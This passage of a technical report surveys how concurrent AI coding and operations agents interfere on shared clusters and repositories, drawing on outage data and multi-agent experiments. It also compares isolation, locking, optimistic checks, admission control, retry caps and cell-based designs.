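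Changes should also be risky when agents make them, since an incompatible package breaks the same programs whoever installs it. Agents may make each change more or less carefully than people do, and the outage records don't show which. The records do suggest treating a new model version as a change to a live system, because if a laboratory switches all its agents at the same moment, a flaw in the new model can affect every experiment at once.

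Outage records are much weaker evidence of how often systems fail. Public reports mostly describe outages severe enough to attract attention, and the number of reports depends on how open a company is. One service in the study by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, far more than most, mainly because the company itself announced so many. They treat their counts as minimums. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability, whereas cars have public bodies that assess their safety.

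Even a complete list of outages would not give an outage rate without the number of users, requests or changes at each service. Ten outages at a service with a million users is a much lower rate per user than ten at a service with a thousand. The Meta study is more useful here because it counts failures per node-day, but it mainly measures hardware reliability.

Operators also get better as systems grow, which can hide the effect of size. Meta's engineers searched for nodes that repeatedly caused failures and found 40 across the two clusters. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. If a cluster triples in size while its engineers make each node three times as reliable, the total number of failures stays the same, and someone who looked only at the total might conclude that size makes no difference.

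Operator mistakes may have become less common for a similar reason. Gunawi and colleagues classified 4% of known causes as human error and noted that studies 15 years earlier had found much higher rates. They also found faults in the scripts that had replaced manual work, so automation had moved some errors into the scripts.

These improvements took years, but a laboratory can add agents much faster. If it goes from 100 agents to 10,000 in a month, its engineers have little time to find the faulty scripts and unsuitable limits that appear as the number grows. The outage record of a service that grew slowly may therefore understate the risk of rapid growth.

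## What happened when researchers ran more agents at once?

Outage records cover decades of failures involving machines and people, but hardly any involving agents. Since late 2025, several groups have given agents similar tasks while varying how many worked at once, from two to 100. Depending on the study, they measured how much work the agents got through, how often their changes conflicted, or whether they succeeded at the task. None measured the accident rate on a working cluster.

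### Up to 80 agents building one game

In one experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, each swarm of 10 to 80 agents built a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and one code repository for 12 hours. Anthropic tried five models and three prompts, one of which put a single agent in charge as CEO. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad.

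Agents proposed their changes as pull requests. As the swarms grew, the share merged into the game by the end fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about one per agent per hour, and both merged few of them. Anthropic says the pull requests often conflicted and that the agents then abandoned them.

Anthropic also measured how much the agents shared code. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the fraction that other agents had written. It then averaged these fractions over the agent's files, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each file would score 0.9, and one that shared no files would score zero.

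Anthropic's text describes the results without exact percentages:

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | a very low share in large swarms | agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | most | very low, with nearly every file dominated by one agent |
| Sonnet 5 | most | higher than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, largely because they stayed out of each other's files. Separate files make text conflicts less likely, so the high merge rate doesn't show that these agents could have handled a shared file. Working in separate files is often sensible, but agents can still read outdated versions of each other's work, and some files, such as a game's main settings, are hard to assign to one agent.

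Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, although code sharing was fairly low for every model. Anthropic doesn't explain Sonnet 5's result. The model's agents may have agreed on changes in the forum first, made smaller edits, or resolved conflicts better, and each explanation would suggest a different lesson for other models.

Separate machines also kept the agents from competing for memory, disk space or ports, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about merging and almost none about contention. Anthropic also had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects, where one agent's missed bug doesn't spoil another's work. Those agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, 266 in all with Mythos Preview. Many agents can therefore work side by side without much trouble when they don't depend on each other's results.

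### From 20 agents to several hundred at Cursor

Cursor, which sells coding agents, ran several hundred of them on its browser project in early 2026, but an earlier design had worked poorly with 20. All the agents in that design had equal roles and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before updating it, so the others had to wait.

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, or one to three according to Lin's longer account of the project. Under the Universal Scalability Law with no coherency term, the contention term α is about 0.3 if 20 agents do the work of three, and higher if they do the work of one or two.

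Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. The project kept changing for long periods without making progress. Like the newer models in the game experiment, these agents avoided conflict without coordinating.

In the final design, planner agents divided up the project and worker agents each completed one task in their own copy of the code. Workers didn't communicate with each other. This system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. If 400 agents were running at the time, each committed about once every 24 minutes.

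Cursor changed the design as well as the number of agents when it went from 20 to hundreds. It introduced separate roles and working copies and rewrote the instructions. Lin doesn't report how well the lock file worked with five agents or how well the planners worked with 20, so we can't tell how much adding agents hurt either design.

The bottleneck also changed. Cursor at one point used an integrator agent to check and merge the workers' output, and hundreds of workers soon queued behind it. After Cursor removed the integrator and limited memory use, the disk became the constraint. A team that measures throughput at one scale may therefore hit a different bottleneck at the next.

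Commit counts are also a poor measure of interference. Lin first wrote that hundreds of workers pushed to one branch with "minimal conflicts", and later that several agents sometimes changed the same file or reworked the same code. Cursor chose to tolerate this because preventing it would have made the system more complicated. Lin gave no count of the conflicts in either account, and the hourly commit total includes work that other agents later undid.

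### Conflicts between 33,596 pull requests

Xu and colleagues provide the best count of conflicts in ordinary software projects. Their dataset contains 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in 2,807 GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers chose 747 pairs of pull requests that had been active at the same time, one pair per project. For each pair, they fetched both branches and tried to merge them with Git. They could do this for only 716 pairs because some of the branches no longer existed.

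Git found a conflict in 41.7% of pairs by different products, such as Codex and Cursor, compared with the 19.8% reported earlier for pairs by the same product. The researchers don't establish why mixed pairs conflict about twice as often. The mixed pairs come from only 122 projects, which may differ from the rest in other ways. About 27% of the reported conflicts arose because one agent deleted a file that the other had edited. In another 15%, both agents created a file in the same place but with different contents.

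Pull requests often overlapped, especially in busy projects. In 79.4% of cases, an agent's pull request was open at the same time as another agent's, or 95% if we count those within a week before or after. About 53% of agent pull requests overlapped with another in projects that had fewer than six in total, compared with about 90% in projects that had more than 100.

Xu and colleagues measured the risk of conflict for a single pair of pull requests, but did not test whether that risk changes with the amount of overlap or the number of pull requests open at once. If every pair had an independent 19.8% chance of conflict, a pull request open alongside three others would conflict with at least one of them 48% of the time, and one open alongside ten others would do so 89% of the time.

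Real conflicts are probably less evenly spread. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested agents' pull requests for conflicts with each project's main branch rather than with other open pull requests. Its overall conflict rate, as cited by Xu and colleagues, was 27.67%. That is well below 89%, perhaps because many competing changes never reach the main branch, or because the same few files cause most of the conflicts. The two studies also sampled different pull requests. *AgenticFlict* found that larger pull requests conflict more often, so a laboratory could see more conflicts simply because its agents start making larger changes.

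### Simulated agents on the same file

Researchers can use scripted programs in place of real agents to vary only the number of agents. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had between 2 and 32 simulated agents rewrite one file at the same time. With n agents, there were n − 1 merge conflicts, because the first change merged cleanly and each later one conflicted with what was already there. So 32 agents produced 31 conflicts, rather than one for each of the 496 possible pairs of agents.

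When a planner gave each simulated agent its own part of the work, there were no conflicts, however many agents ran. The setup guaranteed this, because simulated agents always obey. In a more informative test with real models, one agent renamed a data field that other agents' code relied on. Without a plan, none of the other agents' code used the new name, but all of it did when a plan described the change. The results were the same with two, four and eight agents.

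Sarkar's *Before the Pull Request* (2026) also used 2 to 32 scripted agents, which chose from a fixed pool of tasks. Without coordination, the share of completed work that duplicated another agent's rose with the number of agents and reached 78% at 32. The agents made 410 conflicting edits in that condition. When they used locks and a shared record of finished tasks, the duplicated work disappeared and conflicting edits fell to 48.

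Both researchers were testing coordination tools they had built. They also made sharing unavoidable: Muku gave the agents one file, and Sarkar gave them a fixed-size pool. A laboratory that gives new agents new experiments would see less interference.

### Larger teams, larger problems

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents in which each agent held only part of the data. The agents had to exchange information and all give the same correct answer, for example the largest number in the whole dataset. The study used 30 tasks, three models and three ways to communicate: direct messages, broadcasts and a shared file system. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest model, the success rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100.

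Much of that fall has little to do with coordination. Each agent always held the same amount of data, so a team of 100 had a problem 50 times as large as a team of two. The researchers also gave a single agent all the data, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the results for another of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, on the simplest group of tasks:

| Agents in the team | Success of one agent with all the data | Success of the team |
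|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

As teams grew from 2 to 100 agents, their success rate fell by a factor of 8.2. A single agent's success rate on the same problems fell by a factor of 4.8, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for the difficulty of working as a larger team. Coordination mattered more on the hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data. Teams of 50 and 100 agents never succeeded at these, while a single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time on the 50-agent problems and 10% on the 100-agent problems.

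Agents often answered too early. In one run, an agent answered after hearing from 28 of the 100 agents. *Silo-Bench* attributes the failures mainly to poor reasoning about the information agents had gathered. Yang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Silo-Bench*, reinterpret early answers and disagreements as concurrency problems and say they make up 67.1% of the failures. But that figure is the sum of two percentages of all the runs examined, including successful ones, and it counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. When each run is counted once, 135 of about 300 runs, or 45%, had at least one of the two problems.

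In both problems, the agents failed because they needed each other's information and didn't combine it well. If they ran one at a time, the first would have to guess, because no other agent would have shared its data yet. Neither problem is therefore an interference accident in the sense used here, such as an overwritten file, where each agent would have succeeded alone.

### When extra agents stop helping with code

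Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, had a manager agent divide coding tasks among two, four or eight engineer agents, each with its own copy of the code. Four engineers did better than two at writing a Python library, but eight did worse than four. For reproducing a research paper, using more than two engineers brought almost no improvement and cost more. Geng and Neubig blame overly fine division of the work, the effort of resolving conflicts, and a manager that couldn't keep track of all the engineers.

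The division of work can matter more than the number of agents. The team passed 8.7% of the tests in one run on a library and 34.3% in another run on the same library. In the better run, an engineer was assigned to a file that much of the library depended on; in the worse run, no one was. Because runs can differ this much, a lower pass rate with eight engineers than with four is weak evidence about scale without many repetitions.

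Sub-agents may also help better models less. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared one agent with a main agent that could start up to 20 sub-agents in the same workspace. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added two points.

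Lyu, Yin and Zhang found that much of the earlier gain came from extra checking, which a single agent could be told to do in one sentence. The comparison doesn't isolate interference, because a team could overwrite much of its own work and still score slightly higher than one agent. Li and colleagues, who counted overwrites directly, likewise compared runs with and without sub-agents instead of setting how many there were.

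Adding agents can also increase output while reducing efficiency, so a count of completed tasks alone can hide the loss. In the web development tests by Wu and colleagues, token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient at processing requests and submitting finished work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

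### Do the problems grow faster than the number of agents?

The game experiment is the best evidence that they can. Suppose each agent opens 12 pull requests. If 10 agents merge 80% of theirs, 24 remain unmerged. If 80 agents merge only 20%, 768 remain unmerged, which is 32 times as many from eight times as many agents. The percentages are invented, but whenever the merged share falls and each agent opens about as many pull requests as before, the number left unmerged grows faster than the number of agents.

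This still doesn't follow the square law for pairs of agents. A pull request can remain unmerged because nobody reviewed it, because another agent had already done the same work, or because the 12 hours ran out. The share that fails also can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow.

The earlier formula for the chance that a file changes while an agent is working shows the same pattern. With six minutes between reading and writing, and each agent editing the file once every ten hours, the average number of agents whose file has changed under them is:

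| Agents | Chance for each agent | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1,000 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the number affected by 73, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 16. Muku's simulation starts where this growth has already slowed, because every agent rewrites the same file and all but one of them must conflict. Its linear growth is therefore compatible with faster growth on a project where most agents don't yet collide.

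Some failures become rarer in larger groups. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If every agent takes one fork and waits for another, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. Groups of five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of trials, while groups of ten deadlocked in 10%.

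A likely reason is that this kind of deadlock requires all the agents to get stuck at once, which is less probable with ten agents than with five. The number of forks also doubled with the number of agents, so each agent still competed with only two neighbours. On a cluster, by contrast, adding agents usually doesn't add schedulers or metadata servers. Still, the result shows that adding agents doesn't always increase failures, and that it matters whether a failure requires two agents or all of them.

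The experiments make faster-than-linear growth plausible for agents that share a fixed codebase and don't divide it well, but they don't establish an exponent. They provide stronger evidence that the model and the division of work matter, since with 80 agents each, some models merged most of their pull requests and others very few. In the accident formula, better division lowers b, the accident rate per pair, and Sonnet 5's results suggest that a better model may lower it even when agents share files.

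These gains may not carry over to contention, which the game experiment hardly tested. *AOS-Bench* (2026) came closer to testing it, because it ran tasks in a shared container. A text search of 390 trials found signs of a full disk in 56, of too many processes or open files in 47, of agents waiting for file locks in 29, and of port clashes in 12. But the text might refer to a conflict that did harm, one the system recovered from, or one it was only reasoning about, so the researchers declined to calculate a conflict rate. Measuring that rate for a cluster would require checking each case and repeating the same work with different numbers of agents.

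## What prevents interference, and what does it cost?

Much interference disappears when agents have less to share. A laboratory can give each agent its own working files, software environment, machine or permissions:

| Method | What it separates | What agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies | project files and unfinished edits | packages, ports, temporary directories, memory, disk |
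| Containers | packages and most other files, often also ports and processes | the machine's memory, processors and disk, unless the operator sets limits |
| Machines | memory, processors and local disk as well | network storage, scheduler, code repository, model provider |
| Accounts and permissions | the right to change files and stop jobs | all capacity |

### Separate copies, machines and permissions

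Coding agents usually work in separate Git worktrees. As *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* explains, each worktree has its own directory, branch and index (the list of changes for the next commit), but all worktrees share one stored project history. An agent can't see or overwrite another's unfinished edits, and creating a worktree takes almost no time or disk space. A team can also give each worktree its own port range, scratch database and environment settings file.

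Each experiment also needs its own copy of the code and configuration, because a job may read these files hours after an agent submits it. If the harness copies them into the job's own directory at submission, later edits can't affect the job. With 50 megabytes of code, a thousand copies take up 50 gigabytes, about as much as four checkpoints of a billion-parameter model.

Containers take more storage because each needs its own packages. If 500 agents each have a private 20-gigabyte environment, they use 10 terabytes, though most of the files are identical. Agents can avoid most of this duplication by sharing a read-only base and storing only their own changes. On supercomputers, containers often use the node's network and the user's home directory, so two test servers on the same node can still try to use the same port.

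Giving each agent its own machine stops agents from competing for memory, but it also stops them from using memory that others leave idle. Suppose an agent normally needs 4 gigabytes and briefly needs 32 while it compiles a program. A hundred separate machines need 3,200 gigabytes in total, while one shared machine needs only 680 if no more than ten agents compile at once. That saving is risky to count on when the agents are copies of one model, because they may compile at the same time.

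Permissions add comparatively little overhead. Separate accounts stop an agent from cancelling another agent's jobs, and read-only access stops it from deleting a shared dataset. The main drawback is the delay when an agent legitimately needs access and has to wait for a person to grant it.

### Do separate copies improve the results?

Geng and Neubig tested this with their system CAID, which has a manager agent and several engineer agents. The manager works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns a task only when its prerequisites are complete. Each engineer works in its own worktree and tests its changes before submitting them. The manager then merges them into the main version. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer who submitted the change resolves it.

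For comparison, they also ran teams that shared one workspace, where the manager assigned different files to different engineers and told them not to interfere with each other. These are the average scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | One agent | Team in one workspace | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

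The scores for papers come from an AI judge that graded the code, and the scores for libraries are the average share of tests passed. Neither score measures the share of tasks that agents completed.

On the research papers, the team in one workspace did slightly worse than a single agent, while the team with separate copies did 6.1 points better than the single agent. Instructions worked better for the libraries, probably because a library's existing files show how to divide the work, whereas a manager has to infer the structure of a research project from the paper. The evidence for isolation is only suggestive, because there were just 20 papers and 16 libraries, and the significance tests compare the isolated team with the single agent, not with the team in one workspace.

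The isolated team cost about twice as much as one agent on the papers and over four times as much on the libraries. It also took longer on both, partly because the manager merged and tested changes one at a time.

Separate copies also can't make up for a poor division of work. On a library called simpy, four engineers passed 92.1% of the tests but eight passed only 44.3%. The manager had assigned functions in the same file to several of the eight, so it had to merge competing changes to that file.

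### Why a clean merge can still be wrong

Git compares lines of text, so it can merge two changes that don't work together. Suppose the pixels in an image dataset range from 0 to 255, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60. Agent A changes the data loader to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives values between −2 and 2.25. In a separate copy, agent B adds the same step to the model's code, so the merged code applies it twice.

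Each copy trains correctly, and Git merges them without a conflict because the changes are in different files. But the merged program applies the step twice, which squeezes every pixel into the range from −2.03 to −1.96. Training still runs, but the model can barely tell images apart.

Lyu and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer could in principle catch such errors but usually can't reconstruct each agent's intentions from the merged code alone. A test that checks the pixel range would catch this one, but someone would have to think to write it.

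### Locks and checks on a live system

Agents that change a running cluster need concurrency control, a set of rules for how their reads and writes can overlap, because a laboratory can't give every agent its own copy of the cluster and merge the copies later. The usual goal is serializability, which means the result must match what the agents would have produced by taking turns in some order.

In the Kubernetes case described earlier, agent A repaired three services while agent B created a canary of one of them, and the canary kept the bad image. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would not have produced that result, so it is not serializable.

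Locking is one way to prevent interference. Each agent locks anything it reads or writes and holds those locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents. When Lyu and colleagues tried this, agents A and B both began by reading widely. B couldn't create the canary because A had a read lock on the list of services, and A couldn't repair the original service because B had a read lock on it. This deadlock lasted until the system undid B's work and let A continue. B had to wait for A to finish before starting again.

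Optimistic checking lets both agents work without waiting. Before it accepts an agent's work, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. Agent A passed the check, but agent B failed and had to start again. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one field of its canary was wrong.

| Rule | Total time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 50.2 seconds | good |
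| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | bad |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | good |
| Optimistic checking | 63.7 seconds | good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | good |

Locks and checks both gave the right result but were slower than making the agents take turns. CoAgent, the researchers' own system, was almost as fast as running the agents without coordination.

### Why long thinking times make both methods expensive

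Databases use locks and checks successfully because their transactions usually take milliseconds. If each edit locks a file for 10 milliseconds, up to 360,000 edits can be made to it in an hour. If an agent holds the lock for six minutes while it thinks, only ten can. At that rate, if twenty agents each tried to make one edit an hour, the queue would keep growing.

Optimistic checking avoids the queue but can waste minutes of work each time a save is rejected. In the earlier example, 100 agents each edit a shared file once every ten hours, with six minutes between reading and saving. The file has a 63% chance of changing in that time, so an agent needs about 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 attempts on average. A six-minute edit then takes about 16 minutes, assuming the other agents keep saving at the same rate.

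Yang and colleagues discuss locking single functions instead of whole files, which lets two agents edit different functions at once but requires more record-keeping. They also point out that faster models reduce conflicts, because agents spend less time between reading and writing. An agent can also plan its edit without a lock, then take the lock, reread the file and save within seconds. It has to revise the plan only if the file has changed in a way that affects it.

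Locks also need an expiry time, because agents can fail to release them, as Cursor's agents did. But an agent may still be working when its lock expires. If it then saves without checking the file's version, it can overwrite newer work, much as the slow program did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

### CoAgent lets agents repair their own work

CoAgent puts agents in order at the start, here A before B, and tracks what each one reads, instead of making them wait or start again. When A changed the image that B had already read, CoAgent sent B the new value. B checked the service again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected that one field. B completed the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change.

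These messages go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If they take turns, one number ends at 4 and the other at 2. If both work at once and each reacts to the other's changes, both numbers go to 4, then 2, then 1, and the agents never finish.

If an agent that comes earlier in the order makes its change late, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change and reapplies the two in the right order. Each tool therefore prepares a way to undo its action before carrying it out. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

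Across Lyu and colleagues' ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 15% more tokens. Locks were 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. Optimistic checking was slightly slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. CoAgent's success rate was about five percentage points lower than when agents took turns, because in five of its 100 trials an agent received a message about a change but wrongly decided that it didn't affect its task.

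These trials involved only two agents, on tasks designed to conflict, so they don't show how well CoAgent would handle a large group. CoAgent also requires information about what each tool reads and writes, so agents can't have unrestricted use of the command line. Instead, they ask a helper agent to build approved tools.

On 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, agents with these tools solved 63, and agents with an ordinary command line solved 45. This shows that the restriction need not make agents less capable, but it isn't evidence about interference, because no other working agents competed with them. The tools seem to have helped mainly by suggesting what to check.

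### STORM and the value of shared knowledge

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, argue that separate copies only postpone conflicts until the merge, when they are harder to fix. Their system, STORM, keeps all the agents in one workspace and gives every file a version number. When an agent saves, STORM checks every file the agent has read and rejects the save if any has changed. It then sends the agent the current text and a list of the changes, and briefly reserves the file so that other agents can't immediately cause the next save to fail.

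The researchers compared STORM with worktrees on the same set of 16 Python libraries that Geng and Neubig used, again with four engineers. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library:

| Model | One agent | Team with worktrees | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

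STORM did better than worktrees with all three models, but better than a single agent only with Claude. When all the tests were pooled, which gives more weight to large libraries, STORM scored highest with all three.

The worktree results conflict with those of Geng and Neubig, whose isolated team did better than one agent on these libraries. The two studies used different models, and a single library can change the average a lot. With Claude, the worktree team passed 5.8% of the tests for a library called pyjwt, while the single agent passed all of them. That library alone lowered the team's average by 5.9 points relative to the single agent's, more than the overall difference of 2.6 points. The two studies therefore don't settle whether separate copies help with libraries. On research papers, the worktree team with Claude again did better than the single agent, by 72.7% to 68.7%, and STORM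 scored 74.1%.

Much of STORM's advantage seems to come from shared knowledge. Each agent puts a short comment above every change, giving its name and the change's purpose, and others can read it immediately. Without these comments, Claude's average on the libraries fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, even with the check on saves still running. Agents in separate worktrees can't see such comments until the branches merge. If one of 50 agents fixes a slow data loader in its own copy, the other 49 may each have to find the same fault, and some may fix it in incompatible ways. A shared log of findings could prevent some repeated work without giving agents access to each other's files.

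STORM controls only saves made through its own editor. It can detect a shell command's changes afterwards but can't block them. It also rejects harmless edits when two agents change different functions in one file. In nearly all the runs that failed some tests, agents had changed files outside their tasks, and accepted edits from several agents had overlapped in the same file. Up-to-date information helps agents avoid conflicts, but they can still make incompatible design choices.

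### S-Bus and the limits of rejecting stale work

Khan's S-Bus performs a similar check on text that agents share through a server. The server records what each agent fetches, so agents don't have to report what they read. In one test, four agents each designed part of a data pipeline and read the other three parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, compared with none of 638 when the check was on. The server rejected about 15 saves per run, almost one for every save it accepted.

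Rejections become more common when many agents write to the same entry. With 16 agents, S-Bus rejected 85.6% of attempts. If rejections are independent, an agent allowed five attempts has about a 54% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.856⁵), and it would need about 19 attempts for a 95% chance. In the test where the check raised the share of agents' contributions that survived from a quarter to 100%, it also raised the median run time from 38 seconds to 131.

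Preserving every contribution doesn't always improve the final text. In a test where agents all wrote to one shared entry, an AI judge found contradictions in every final text produced with the check, compared with about 86% of those produced without it. The check had preserved all the contributions, including contradictory ones. When each agent had its own entry, the texts were coherent whether or not the agents had read outdated information. For shared writing, letting one agent combine the contributions may work better.

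A laboratory may not need new software to reject stale saves. Khan set up two common databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, to reject them as S-Bus does, and neither let one through. S-Bus was faster in the initial comparison, but most of that advantage disappeared when all three used server software written in the same language.

None of these systems covers all the information an agent has. In one of Khan's coding tests, 74% of agents' references to shared entries were to ones they hadn't fetched in that step. Keeping a record for the whole session covers most of these references, but a server still can't detect whether an agent used the information or only mentioned it.

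### Quotas and admission control

Checks on reads and writes don't protect a disk or scheduler from too many legitimate requests. Quotas can, by capping each user's share, but the right size is hard to choose. For the thousand jobs that each save a 12-gigabyte checkpoint to a disk with 10 terabytes free, equal quotas of 10 gigabytes would keep the jobs within the free space but prevent all of them from saving their checkpoints. Raising the quotas to 12 gigabytes would allow each checkpoint, but the thousand together would need 12 terabytes.

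Admission control makes each job reserve what it needs before it starts. The first 833 jobs would start and the other 167 would wait. A job might wait an hour at the beginning, but it wouldn't fail after eight hours of training. However, reserved space stays empty until the job uses it. Agents also have a reason to reserve more than they need, especially if one of their earlier jobs failed because it ran out of space.

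### Staggered starts and randomised retries

Spreading the same work over time can also prevent an overload. Suppose 200 jobs each load 50 gigabytes of data at startup, and the file system can deliver 10 gigabytes per second. If all the jobs start together and share the bandwidth equally, they all finish loading after 1,000 seconds. If one starts every five seconds, each loads at full speed. The last job still finishes loading after 1,000 seconds, but the average job finishes after about 500. If the scheduler assigns processors to each job only when it starts, staggering also cuts the time those processors sit idle during loading from 1,000 seconds to five.

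Retries benefit from spacing for the same reason. Programs often double the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. But if 1,000 agents fail at the same moment and follow this rule exactly, they also retry at the same moments. A scheduler that answers 100 requests a second needs ten seconds to clear each burst. If every agent instead picks a random moment in the next 20 seconds, the scheduler receives about 50 requests a second, half its capacity. The agents wait ten seconds on average before they retry, which is usually short compared with the time they spend generating text.

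### A cap on retries

Randomised delays can't end a retry storm if the total number of retries is too high. Suppose 800 agents send a scheduler 80 new requests a second and it can answer 100. Agents give up on a request after ten seconds. The scheduler then stops responding for a minute. Its highest possible load depends on the retry rule:

| Retry rule | Highest load per second | When the scheduler returns |
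|---|---|---|
| Up to three retries per request | 320 | may stay overloaded |
| One retry per request | 160 | may stay overloaded |
| Retries capped at 10% of new requests | 88 | recovers |

With the 10% cap, at most 88 × 60 = 5,280 requests are waiting when the scheduler returns. It answers at least 12 more requests each second than it receives, so the queue falls below 1,000 in at most (5,280 − 1,000)/12 seconds, or about six minutes. New requests then get answers within ten seconds, so agents have no reason to retry and the rest of the queue clears faster.

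Load shedding, or turning requests away when the system is too busy, can shorten the recovery. If the scheduler holds at most 500 requests and immediately rejects the rest, an accepted request waits no more than five seconds. Useful work then resumes almost as soon as the scheduler returns.

Isaacs and colleagues built a model that can help operators decide when to start rejecting requests. For their server, which handles ten requests a second, a lasting overload became likely once about 40 requests were queued and at least 30 more were waiting to be retried. They consider retries, queues, load shedding and similar measures effective against the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, but they give no figures.

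With a retry cap, most requests that fail during an outage are not retried. The harness therefore needs to save the affected tasks and resume them later, or many agents will report failures that waiting would have avoided. The cap also has to cover every layer that retries, from the library to the harness.

### Agents that can start more agents

A limit on each agent doesn't limit the total if agents can create others. In Cursor's final design, which Lin describes, a planner could divide its task among subplanners, which could then do the same. Suppose each agent may have ten jobs in the queue. If a planner starts 20 subplanners and each of them starts 20 workers, the 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 agents have a combined limit of 4,210 jobs.

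If an agent and all the agents it starts share one allowance, starting another agent makes the shares smaller instead of raising the total. For example, if the first planner is allowed 200 jobs, it can give ten to each subplanner, which has to divide them among its workers. On a single machine, Linux can similarly limit the total memory and processor use of a program and everything it starts, including background programs that keep running after an agent has stopped.

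Such an allowance can be unfair or wasteful. If all the agents draw from one pool, a single subplanner can use it up, just as one busy agent can use up Slurm's limit on requests per user. Fixed shares prevent this, but part of a share goes unused when its subplanner has little to do. Giving 100 agents their own accounts makes it harder for them to cancel each other's jobs, but if the scheduler limits each account, the agents have 100 allowances between them. The operator then also needs a limit on the whole project.

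### Dividing the cluster into cells

An operator can contain failures by dividing a cluster into cells, each with its own scheduler, storage and group of agents. If a retry storm disables one of ten equal cells, the other nine keep working. Cells also reduce the number of pairs of agents that can interfere with each other.

The disadvantage is that a busy cell can't borrow capacity from a quiet one. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each use a service 10% of the time, a service with room for 130 is over its limit 0.1% of the time. Now suppose ten cells each have 100 agents and room for 13:

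| Arrangement | Total capacity | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service | 130 | 0.1% |
| Ten cells with room for 13 each | 130 | 12% in each cell |
| Ten cells with room for 20 each | 200 | 0.1% in each cell |

Average use is the same, but random variation matters more in a small group, so restoring the original level of protection takes 54% more capacity. Large jobs may also no longer fit. For example, a 100-node cell can't run a job that needs 128 nodes.

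Cells also provide little protection from a fault they all share. If a new prompt makes agents flood the scheduler, introducing it everywhere at once can disable all ten cells. An operator who introduces it in one cell first may notice the problem before it affects the others.

### Should agents prevent collisions or repair them?

Yang and colleagues want developers to build explicit concurrency control into systems of many agents. They argue that the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. Agents could negotiate with each other instead, but this uses model time and is hard for people to check. They also argue that having all copies of the data agree eventually is not enough, because agents may already have acted on wrong information.

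In its browser project, Cursor first required commits to be completely correct, which stalled the system. It then chose to tolerate some collisions. Lin reports that this used some extra tokens but kept the system simpler and gave better results overall. In a later run, the agents restructured the project so heavily that much of it broke, but they had the code working again within a few days.

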